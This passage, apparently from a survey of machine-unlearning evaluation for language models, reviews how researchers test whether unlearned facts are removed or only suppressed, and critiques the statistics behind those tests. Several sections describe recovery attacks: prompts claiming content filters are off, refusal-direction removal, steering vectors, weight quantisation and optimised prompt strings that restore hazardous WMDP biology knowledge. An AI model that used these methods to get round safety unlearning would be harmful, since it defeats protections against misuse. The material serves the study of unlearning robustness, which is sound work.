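Unlearning sometimes fails even to suppress the behaviour outside the training examples. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, studied this with skills instead of facts. They turned 21 tasks into two-choice questions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the correct answers to each, then tried to make it forget each skill by training it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers.

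To measure the result, they used new questions from the same task and calculated

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 1/2)

If fine-tuning raises accuracy to 90% and forgetting lowers it to 70%, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the model is guessing, and a ratio of 0 means it has lost no accuracy.

The model learned to give nearly random answers to the training questions, but the effect on new questions varied widely by task. It carried over well to tasks such as entailment, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In science and everyday physical reasoning, the model often still answered new questions correctly, even when they closely resembled the training questions. Training on 100 examples instead of 1,000, or on reversed answers instead of random ones, made little difference.

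How far forgetting spread depended more on the task used for testing than on the task used for training. Training on random answers to science questions left the model good at science but made it guess on entailment questions. Forgetting spread somewhat more in tasks where the model had been less confident and where its hidden states varied less from question to question, but neither measure predicted which individual examples it would forget. Even where the skill seemed lost, simple classifiers could still recover correct answers from the model's hidden states.

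The study covers only one simple unlearning method, but it shows that a low score on the forget set can overstate even the apparent forgetting. A test therefore needs questions that were not in the forget set.

### Which texts belong in the forget set?

With TOFU and similar test sets, the researcher knows exactly what the model should forget. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but copies and fragments may be scattered throughout the training data. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), Jha, Allouah and colleagues found traces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Matches of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song. Its lines also appear in places such as a computer program and a restaurant review.

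A new song can also contain older text. One by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so a model might be able to continue the quoted lines without having seen the song.

The researchers built a test set from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They divided each work into overlapping passages, gave a model 100 characters, and calculated its probability of producing exactly the next 100. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. For each model, they then tried to suppress 50 works while leaving its ability to reproduce others intact.

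The researchers compared forget sets built from a keyword search of a training corpus with forget sets built from the test passages themselves. Nobody would have the test passages in practice, but using them shows what happens when finding relevant text is no longer a problem. The table gives averages for three models. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

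| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
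| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

The same search results led to almost no suppression with SimNPO and almost complete suppression with UNDIAL, so neither the forget set nor the method determines the outcome alone. The forget sets also differed in size, which changed the amount of training. Part of SimNPO's gain from using the test passages may come from more training rather than better-chosen text.

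No combination was selective, because whenever the models almost stopped reciting the requested works, they also stopped reciting most of the others. Jha and colleagues suggest that different works share much of the text that supports them. The models may instead have learned to avoid verbatim recitation in general, which would be suppression of the kind seen in chat models. Retraining them on unrelated novels and then testing whether they recite the requested works, as Liu and colleagues did, could help decide between these explanations.

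### When suppression is enough

Jha and colleagues aim to stop a model from reciting a work, such as a novel, while preserving its knowledge of the plot and author. Reliable suppression is enough if the purpose is to keep protected text out of a chatbot's answers. The weights could still contain a copy, however, which may matter legally.

Suppression can also be enough to protect against misuse if users can't access the weights. Li and colleagues designed their method for models that a company runs on its own computers, where an attacker sees only the output. They propose giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. This works only if the suppression also withstands hostile prompts. It fails if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, since a few harmless-looking examples may be enough to reverse the suppression. Anyone with modest computing resources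 could do the same to a model with open weights.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that answer "I don't know" too readily. Such answers may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent unwanted output, but not if it is to reproduce a model that never saw the data. Many requests to delete personal information rest on this stronger standard.

Whether hidden knowledge matters can depend on the purpose of the unlearning. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearning to make a model behave like a teachable beginner. Teaching restored part of the lost performance. The goal is a believable student, so it does little harm if some of the apparent learning is recovery of hidden knowledge.

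*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes making a model unlearn a well-known algorithm and then testing whether it can work the algorithm out again, with or without hints. If the algorithm is still in the weights, a correct answer may come from memory, so the experiment cannot show that the model reinvented it.

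## What can be found out without retraining the model?

Retraining can bring back suppressed facts, but every training step might also teach the model something new. Some tests avoid this risk by not training the model any further. The easiest of these tests change only the prompt, while others read the hidden states, alter them as the model runs, or round the weights to lower precision.

### Asking in a different way

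Unlearning trains a model on particular texts or questions, so it may suppress answers only to similar prompts. To check, a tester can reword a question, make it multiple-choice, translate it, or put related material in front of it. In an early survey, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried several of these on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed unfamiliar with the books by those researchers' own measure, but it answered trivia questions about them roughly as well as the original model.

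*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then made four copies forget two of those authors, using a different unlearning method on each copy. All four easily passed TOFU's forget quality test. The researchers then had a second model write prompts in eight styles for each of 40 questions, and rewrite any prompts that failed. Some prompts gave the unlearned model a role to play, and others claimed that its content filters were off. A third model judged how much of the right answer each reply revealed.

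The judge found leaks in 72.8% to 84.3% of replies, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts produced leaks in 45% to 70% of replies, but the rate reached 95% with RMU when the model had to complete a text.

Some of these leaks are clearly real. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how the professions of one invented author's parents had influenced his writing. The model that wrote the prompts had not been trained on the invented authors, so it could not have supplied the sentence.

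The overall percentages are less reliable, because the judge scored replies from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. One unlearned model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The judge gave this 0.74, although the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A human annotator checked ten replies and found that the judge was right on seven.

A correct reply may be a guess. The researchers' main example is a model that had almost perfect forget quality but still gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which his name suggests. The 87.5% is roughly how high the score can go when a model retains the facts. Running the same test on a control model would show how high it can go without them.

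Failing to recover a fact through prompts is weak evidence that it has been removed. For example, Gupta and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But they measured leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, so if that answer was in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored close to zero.

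The models may also have been unable to answer in those languages before unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned the TOFU facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions, but only 10 to 15 on the same questions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Telling it to answer in English raised its score on German questions by 61 points. It had understood the questions and stored many of the answers, but could not give them in German. A low score on translated questions is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the model could answer them before unlearning.

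Adding related context to the prompt can also fail to recover answers. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested 44 unlearned models on 25 questions, putting five other questions and answers on the same subject before each one. This helped no model answer more than two additional questions correctly. But in many of the same models, altering the hidden states made words from the right answers appear more often, so the failure of the prompts did not show that the information was gone.

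### Asking many times

Testers often record only a model's most probable answer, which can hide a suppressed fact that still has some probability. They can instead draw answers at random according to the model's probabilities and repeat the question many times. If the right answer has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives an answer 2% of the time, a single try will usually miss it, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the answer never appears in 100 tries, its probability is unlikely to be above about 3%, though it may still be greater than zero.

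However, a model with no information about the answer can also produce it this way. Suppose there are 50 plausible home towns and the model picks one at random each time. Each try has a 2% chance of being right, so the chance of at least one right answer in 100 tries is also 87%. On a four-choice question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. But the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had 67,200 possible birthdays, so 100 guesses would include the right one only about 0.15% of the time.

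Testers should therefore count how often the right answer appears and compare that with a chance baseline. A control model gives the best baseline, but asking the same model about other people takes less work. Suppose the model answers "Boston" 6 times in 100 for Ada Brook, the invented Bostonian from the earlier example, but 2 times in 100 for people from elsewhere. If the true rate were 2%, the model would give that answer 6 or more times by chance in about 1.5% of such tests. One such result among dozens of questions would be weak evidence, but a similar excess across most of them would be good evidence of stored facts.

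Rewriting failed prompts creates a similar problem, because each new reply gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. If a judge accepted 10% of wrong answers, five independent wrong answers would produce at least one false leak 41% of the time.

### Reading the hidden states

A model may compute an answer internally without giving it. To look for such answers, testers use linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. A probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by its own weight and adds up the results:

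s = w·h + b

Here w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. The tester might run the model on true and false statements about where invented people come from, and train the probe to give true statements a positive score. If hidden states had two numbers, a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 would score the state (3, 1) as 5 and the state (1, 3) as −1.

The tester then tries the probe on people who were not in its training data. If the cities were assigned at random, the probe can't learn Ada Brook's home town from other people's labels. Success well above chance therefore suggests that the model still distinguishes her true home town from false ones. A control model is still useful, because true and false statements may differ in other ways, such as how common the cities are.

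Probes read the hidden states a model produces for particular prompts, not its weights, so they can miss facts that other tests recover. RMU unlearning scrambles those states, which probably explains why probes did badly on RMU models even though people could still extract answers with handwritten prompts.

A linear probe also finds only information that a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's state can reveal. Suppose true statements produce the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while false ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no weighted sum can separate them. A more complex classifier could, but it would need enough examples to learn the pattern rather than memorise its training data.

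Comparing hidden states before and after unlearning gives even less direct evidence. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that the states stayed very similar in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This would fit a model that still retrieves the facts but no longer expresses them. However, the researchers caution that two hidden states can point in nearly the same direction without containing the same facts. Even unrelated questions produced states that scored as highly similar.

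### Steering the model back towards an answer

Altering the hidden states can show whether the model is able to use the information in them. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a tester adds to or subtracts from hidden states while the model runs. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* used steering on models that had learned to say they did not know the answers about certain TOFU authors. The procedure had three steps:

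1. Start with the model that knows all the authors, and make a separate copy unlearn a different group of authors.
2. Ask both models the same English questions about that group. At each layer, average the difference between their hidden states and scale the result to length 1, giving a vector g.
3. Ask the unlearned model being tested about the authors it was supposed to forget. At three neighbouring layers, replace its hidden state h with

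h′ = h − α‖h‖g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and α sets the strength of the push. In English, α was 0.5, so the researchers subtracted a vector half as long as the hidden state.

The vector is the same for every question at a given layer and comes from questions about other authors, so it can't contain the missing answers. Yet it recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Vectors taken from English questions also helped in the other languages. Random vectors of the same size produced only small gains, so the recovery depended on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

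The researchers tuned the steering on the same facts they used to measure recovery, so they describe the result as an upper limit. Random vectors also don't fully control for guessing, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" will sometimes guess an author's gender or genre correctly. Guessing is unlikely to explain a 90% recovery, but applying the same vector to a model that never learned about those authors would show how much it contributes.

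When steering fails, the tester may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or unlearning may have hidden each fact in a different way. Palit and colleagues found that correcting the common shift could not undo the changes specific to individual facts. A single steering vector has the same limitation.

### Removing a direction

Steering pushes hidden states along a chosen direction, whereas direction removal deletes whatever they already contain along it. If u is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

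h′ = h − (h·u)u

With u = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while a state of (0, 4) does not change.

An unlearned model may simply be refusing to answer, which can be tested by disabling refusal. In many chat models, a single direction in the model's activations largely controls refusal, so removing it should reveal any answers that refusal was hiding. In 2026 experiments on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a direction that cleanly controlled refusal was found in only one, made with a variant of RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on WMDP's biology questions did not improve. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

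Because the drop in refusals confirms that the intervention worked, this null result is good evidence that refusal was not hiding the answers in that model, but not that the answers were gone. For the other five models, the test could not show whether refusal was hiding the answers.

Another direction is the average difference between the hidden states of the original and unlearned models on text from the forget set. Removing it did bring answers back in the same model, raising accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. For standard RMU, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9%. Random directions had no significant effect, and accuracy on MMLU, the general test, stayed about the same. Two of the six models showed no confirmed recovery.

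These accuracy scores compare the probabilities a model gives to the four options, so they can rise even if the model can't explain its choice. In a small sample of questions where removing the direction changed the two RMU-type models' answers, only 40% to 47% of the written explanations supported the correct answer. The NPO model's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the question. The reported gains are also the best results from several settings, so gains on new questions may be smaller.

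### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory. With 4 bits per weight, each weight in a group can take only 16 values. If these values are 0.1 apart, a weight that was 0.32 before unlearning and 0.34 afterwards rounds to 0.3 in both cases, so rounding erases the change.

More generally, suppose unlearning changes each weight by an amount δ that is smaller than the spacing Δ, and the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values. The share of weights that round to the same value before and after unlearning is then

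1 − |δ|/Δ

With a change of 0.01 and a spacing of 0.1, that share is 90%. The other 10% move by a full 0.1, so rounding erases most of the small changes made by unlearning and enlarges the rest.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding uses no data about the forgotten facts, so it can't have supplied them. The researchers explain that these methods protect other abilities by changing the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes.

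They therefore proposed making larger changes to selected parts of the model. This can help unlearning survive rounding, but a large change may still only suppress a fact. Rounding can also damage a model's ability to answer, so a tester should round the original model too and check that it still gives the right answers.

### Do tightly clustered hidden states show knowledge?

Peleg and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether knowledge is recoverable without having to recover it. They give a model a question together with its correct answer, and average the hidden states over the whole text. They then replace the names in the text, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden, and subtract the new average from the old one:

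Δv = h(original text) − h(renamed text)

The subtraction should cancel what the two texts have in common and leave what the model associates with the subject. The researchers expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. To measure this, they split the questions into ten groups, find the average direction for each group, and calculate

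D = 2 − 2c̄

where c̄ is the average cosine similarity between the groups' directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so D is 0 when the groups agree completely and 2 when their directions are all at right angles.

They tested ten models on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered. D was lower for Harry Potter in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it was 0.41 for Harry Potter and 1.36 for the invented authors, or average cosine similarities of about 0.80 and 0.32.

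However, the two sets of questions differ in more than the models' knowledge of the subject. The Harry Potter questions come from one fictional world and share one table of replacement names. Many of the differences therefore contain the same change, from Harry Potter to Alex Ryden, and would point in similar directions even in a model with no knowledge of the books. The TOFU questions cover many authors, each with a different replacement name, so their differences would tend to vary in direction anyway. The researchers repeated the comparison with Star Wars, but that is also a single fictional world, compared with the same invented authors.

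The results for individual models add to this doubt. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | Harry Potter questions answered correctly | D for Harry Potter | D for invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.2% | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9% | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.3% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Gemma 2B had the tightest clustering of all ten models but answered the fewest Harry Potter questions correctly. Qwen2.5 14B answered the most correctly, but its clustering for Harry Potter was hardly tighter than for invented authors it could not have known. On a related measure, both Qwen2.5 models had more scatter for Harry Potter than for the invented authors. Question accuracy is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge, but these results suggest that D reflects something besides stored knowledge.

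A fairer test would measure D for the TOFU authors before and after fine-tuning a model on them, using the same questions and replacement names both times. The texts would be identical, so differences between the subjects could not explain a drop in D. Fine-tuning a second copy on other authors would show how much of the drop came from fine-tuning in general.

Peleg and colleagues also measured clustering after unlearning and compared it with how well several attacks recovered answers. When attacks used examples in the prompt, more scatter was associated with less recovery, with a rank correlation of −0.51 (0 means no consistent relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). For steering, and for optimised prompts that may themselves contain the answer, more scatter was associated with more recovery on related measures. The researchers suggest that scattered hidden states may give these attacks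 more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this. For now, a tester can't tell from the amount of scatter alone whether a model is safer or more vulnerable.

The link between clustering and in-context recovery may also come from differences between subjects. The researchers made models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Even before unlearning, Shakespeare had the tightest clustering in all three models they used. After unlearning, examples in the prompt improved accuracy in 10 of the 15 Shakespeare runs, but in only 5 of the 29 others, and in those 5 by at most two questions out of 25. These differences between subjects could therefore produce the correlation even if clustering is unrelated to how well unlearning worked. Calculating the correlation separately for each subject would help to test this.

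## How does retraining separate hidden facts from removed ones?

Retraining can change any weight in a model, so it can undo forms of suppression that survive a new prompt or a steering vector. Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on the others, so the retraining does not supply the tested answers. An older approach measures how quickly a model relearns the lost facts themselves.

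### Why relearning speed has no clear baseline

Suppose an unlearned model needs 40 steps of training on a list of birthdays before it gets 90% of them right. Training shows it the answers, so it would eventually reach 90% even if it had lost every birthday. If a model that never learned the birthdays needs 400 steps, the unlearned model probably retained something, but if that model needs only 45, there is little sign that it did. This comparison can't be made for facts from pretraining, because nobody has an otherwise identical model trained without them.

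Relearning speed also depends on things other than whether the fact is still stored. Practice with a question format can make relearning faster, and general damage to the model can make it slower. Some researchers slow it down on purpose. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which includes tests on image classifiers, treats a long delay as a sign of successful unlearning. The measured delay grew slightly when retraining used smaller steps, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

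A long delay may deter someone with little time or computing power, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger tried their own test on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to hidden states to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model.

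### Training on some facts and testing on others

The test starts with a list of facts that the model knows and that unlearning should remove. The facts have to be independent, meaning that nobody could realistically work out one of them from the rest. Deeb and Roger split the list at random into two groups, T and V, and then take three steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to T and V together.
2. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
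3. Test it on V.

If unlearning has given the model a general tendency not to answer questions about the unlearned facts, retraining it on some of those facts (T) should weaken that tendency for the rest (V) as well. T doesn't contain the answers to V, so if the retrained model gets far more of V right than guessing would allow, it must have kept the information in its weights.

They write the aim of an unlearning developer as

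U* = argmin_U max_R E[A_V(R_T(U(θ)))]

Here U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning both groups, and R_T is a recovery attempt that may use T but not V. A_V is the accuracy on V after that attempt, and E is the average over random splits. The best unlearning method, U*, is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy after the most successful recovery attempt. Retraining on T is only one such attempt, so its result is a lower bound on what someone could recover.

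Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions, each with four possible answers:

- *Years* asks when events of the 20th century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain.
- *MMLU* is the general test, with its subjects sorted into ten categories that have little in common. Four categories served as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is a filtered version of the questions on biology and cybersecurity in WMDP. The filter removed questions that test skills and questions too similar to another one, which cut the number from 3,260 to 785.
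- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random birth years. The researchers had to teach these to the model by fine-tuning, whereas it had learned the facts in the other three sets during pretraining.

WMDP needed filtering because some questions in the original set test the same fact. For example, two questions concern the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining would supply the answer.

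In the main experiments, on Llama 3 8B, the researchers retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They ran each test with two choices of V and averaged the results. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a simple method that trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

The researchers wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning and used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. A method therefore couldn't do well just by making the model fail at one question format.

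### How much came back

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the target facts more than training on false statements did. Retraining on T then restored accuracy on V to near its original level for all three sets of pretrained facts. The recovery rate, which compares the unlearned model with the original, was at least 88% for every method.

The requirement to keep other abilities intact doesn't explain these results. On Years, the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the target facts. It often did so even when they dropped the retain term from the loss.

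The recovery rate is

R = A_V(unlearned model after retraining) / A_V(original model after retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because training on the questions could raise its score too. Suppose the original model scores 80% on V after retraining on T, and the unlearned model scores 72%. The recovery rate is then 72/80, or 90%.

This overstates how much knowledge came back, because both models get some questions right by guessing. With four options, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer actually knows a share

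K = (A − 25%) / 75%

of the answers, where A is its accuracy. The original model knows about 73% and the unlearned model about 63%, so the corrected recovery rate is about 85%. The difference is much larger at the bottom of the scale. A model that knew nothing would score 25%, which gives an uncorrected recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%, when the right figure is zero.

The same correction lowers the 88% recovery rate, but not enough to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The rate would fall to about 83% if the original model scored 80%, and to about 79% if it scored 60%.

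How the researchers chose their settings can also inflate scores. They tried six learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through T, and reported the best result on V. With 157 questions, a model that only guesses averages 25%, with a typical run about 3.5 points above or below that. The best of 36 independent runs of guessing would average about 32%. The real runs share the same questions and starting model, so the inflation is probably smaller. The inflation matters little for a score of 72%, but it can make a score near chance look like a small recovery.

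### Did unlearning remove the birthdays?

For Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on false statements.

A recovery rate just under 35% means that retraining recovered very little. Even if the original model got every question right after retraining, the unlearned model would have scored less than 35%, which corresponds to knowing at most 13% of the answers. If the original model scored lower, that 13% would be lower too.

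As a control, Deeb and Roger also retrained a copy of the model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2% (unrelated to the 31% in the example above). Learning some birthdays therefore gives a model little or no help with the others, as expected with random data. The two unlearned models did hardly better, if at all, than this control.

The birthdays may therefore be gone from the weights, or they may still be there but suppressed, and retraining on other birthdays failed to bring them back. The RMU result is some evidence for removal. The same retraining recovered birthdays after a different unlearning method, so the test does work on this kind of fact.

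The researchers also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They trained just the lower half of its layers on the birthdays, until it scored 98%. They then froze that half and used gradient difference to unlearn the birthdays in the upper half. Unlearning did not change the weights that stored the birthdays, so the information had to still be there.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others, which should be harder to undo than a general refusal to give birthdays. They used other random birthdays as the retain set, the facts the model was supposed to keep. After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the target birthdays and 82% on the retain set. Retraining it on some of the target birthdays quickly raised its accuracy on the held-out targets to 83%.

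That score is as high as the model's score on the birthdays it was supposed to keep, but lower than the original 98%. After correction for guessing, the test recovered about 79% of the knowledge in a model that had lost none of it. So when a test recovers somewhat less than 100% of the knowledge, all of it may still be in the model, but suppressed.

This makes removal a more plausible explanation for the low birthday scores. But in the artificial case, the researchers confined the hiding to the upper layers, whereas ordinary unlearning can change every layer. They say it is unclear how well the result carries over to models that hide knowledge in more natural ways.

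Deeb and Roger suspect that birthdays were easier to remove than the other facts because fine-tuning stores facts through shallow changes that further training easily reverses. If so, experiments with invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Roger draws this lesson in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the test, but notes that it comes from a single set of facts.

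In the first version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the information. In their correction, they don't explain how a few duplicate names could have had such a large effect.

Evidence from TOFU also complicates the explanation, because learning a fact in fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove it. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning too, yet Hu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues recovered facts about them that were not in the retraining data. To test the effect of when a fact is learned, researchers could teach one version of a model invented facts during pretraining and another version the same facts afterwards, then apply the same unlearning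 to both.

### Can the test itself teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many recovery tests cannot settle whether unlearning worked. Some tests may give the model new information, and the result can change with the form of the questions.

Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on other questions, which they describe as being about different people. The model had never encountered any of these authors, so the improvement could not have come from recovering knowledge about them.

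Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations, meaning patterns that happen to link the questions to their answers. They don't identify the patterns, but an author's name might suggest a birthplace, for example, or the right options might differ in style from the wrong ones. Each author also has ten questions, which must all go on the same side of the split so that the training questions don't reveal anything about the people in the test.

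This is effectively the same control that Deeb and Roger ran with their birthday dataset, but here retraining noticeably improved the accuracy of a model that lacked the knowledge. A rise in accuracy on TOFU after retraining is therefore ambiguous unless the tester knows how much a control model improves. The problem is less serious for exact titles or full names, which are much harder to guess than the right answer among four options.

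### Why the form of the question matters

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues retrained two models that had undergone unlearning, one with NPO on multiple-choice questions about biology and the other with RMU on long texts. They retrained each model on related harmless material, either as questions or as texts. The models tended to recover knowledge from fewer examples when the retraining material had the same form as the unlearning material. A tester who doesn't know which form the developer used could therefore underestimate how much knowledge the model still has.

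Yoon and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They compared how unlikely two parts of each answer became during unlearning: the stock phrase ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. As unlearning continued, it suppressed the phrase more and more relative to the name. Retraining on answers with the same phrase restores the phrase, and the model can then produce the name after it.

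The method of scoring also matters. Feng and colleagues compare two ways to read a model's choice. In the first, the model sees the question with its four options, and the tester takes the letter with the highest probability:

choice = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of P(ℓ | question and options)

In the second, the model sees only the question, and the tester checks which answer it finds most likely as text:

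choice = argmax over a of (1/|a|) log P(a | question)

where |a| is the length of answer a. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing just because they contain more words.

Retraining brought unlearned models back to the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by the first method but not by the second, especially after NPO. The researchers also searched for short texts that would make a model answer correctly. Both RMU and NPO made such texts much harder to find when the model had to rank the right letter above every other token. But when it had to write out the answer, NPO made them easier to find than in the original model.

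A low score in one format is weak evidence that the information is gone. Even if a model does badly at writing out the answers, a high score on multiple-choice questions shows that its weights still contain relevant information, as long as the retraining data can't supply the answers and a control model stays near chance.

### Could a prompt carry the missing answers?

Feng and colleagues extend their objection to tests that leave the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues had used an automated search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues ask whether the string helped the model retrieve answers it still had or supplied those answers itself.

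The argument compares two quantities. One answer out of four takes two bits to specify, so with about 1,300 questions, getting 55% right would take roughly

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

Each token in the string comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string could hold about

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

In principle, then, the string could hold all the needed answers. The first figure is too high because it ignores guessing. A string that specified 520 answers and left the model to guess the other 780 would also give about 55% accuracy, and 520 answers take only 1,040 bits.

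But the string may not contain the answers, even though it has room for them. The search used fewer than ten examples, and the answers to ten four-choice questions amount to only 20 bits. Information about any other answers would have to come from the models used in the search. If it came from the unlearned model, that is the evidence the tester wants. But it could have come from the original model, because the search also rewarded strings that made the unlearned model's hidden states resemble those of the original. A cleaner test would leave the original model out of the search.

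The validity of a retraining test depends on whether the information in the retraining data or the prompt helps with the tested facts. Disqualifying tests based on capacity alone would rule out every retraining test, since a model's weights can absorb far more than 1,500 bits.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that a string can supply answers. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used this model and seven of the questions to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

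This differs from the situation they criticise, because the search used a model that had just learned all the test answers. The result shows at most that a string can transfer answers from a model that has them. It may not show even that, because the ordinary version had not undergone unlearning and may have known more biology than its 39.9% score reflected. The string could just have helped it with multiple-choice questions. Overfitting the first model to randomly chosen wrong answers would be one way to test this. If the resulting string pushed the ordinary model towards those wrong answers, it would have to contain information about them.

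### What a control model adds

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they recommend that researchers state how much a test could add. *Downstream task awareness* means testing a model in the ways people will use it, including having it write free-form answers, and reporting the results for each format.

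Independent facts go a long way towards meeting the first principle. Retraining on 628 questions adds plenty of information to a model, but if the facts are truly independent, none of it concerns the 157 tested ones. In practice there may be leftover clues, as in TOFU, and a control model measures how much they help. A tester can then replace the 25% for guessing with the control model's score:

E = (A_u − A_c) / (A_o − A_c)

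A_u, A_o and A_c are the accuracies on V of the unlearned, original and control models after the same retraining. Suppose the unlearned model scores 72% and the original 80%, as before. If the control scores 25%, E is about 85%. If clues in the questions raise the control's score to 50%, E falls to 73%. If the unlearned model also scores only 50%, E is zero, although the uncorrected recovery rate would be 63%.

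Retraining can substantially raise a model's scores on something it never learned. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers trained from scratch without one of ten classes. At first, they never identified the missing class correctly. After the paper's relearning procedure, they recognised between 12.2% and 54.1% of its images, depending on the class. Because these models had no memory of the class to recover, the same scores from a classifier made to forget the class would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

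*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends judging an unlearned model against one retrained without the forget set. The comparison would cover hidden states as well as answers, to see whether any remaining differences look random or follow a pattern.

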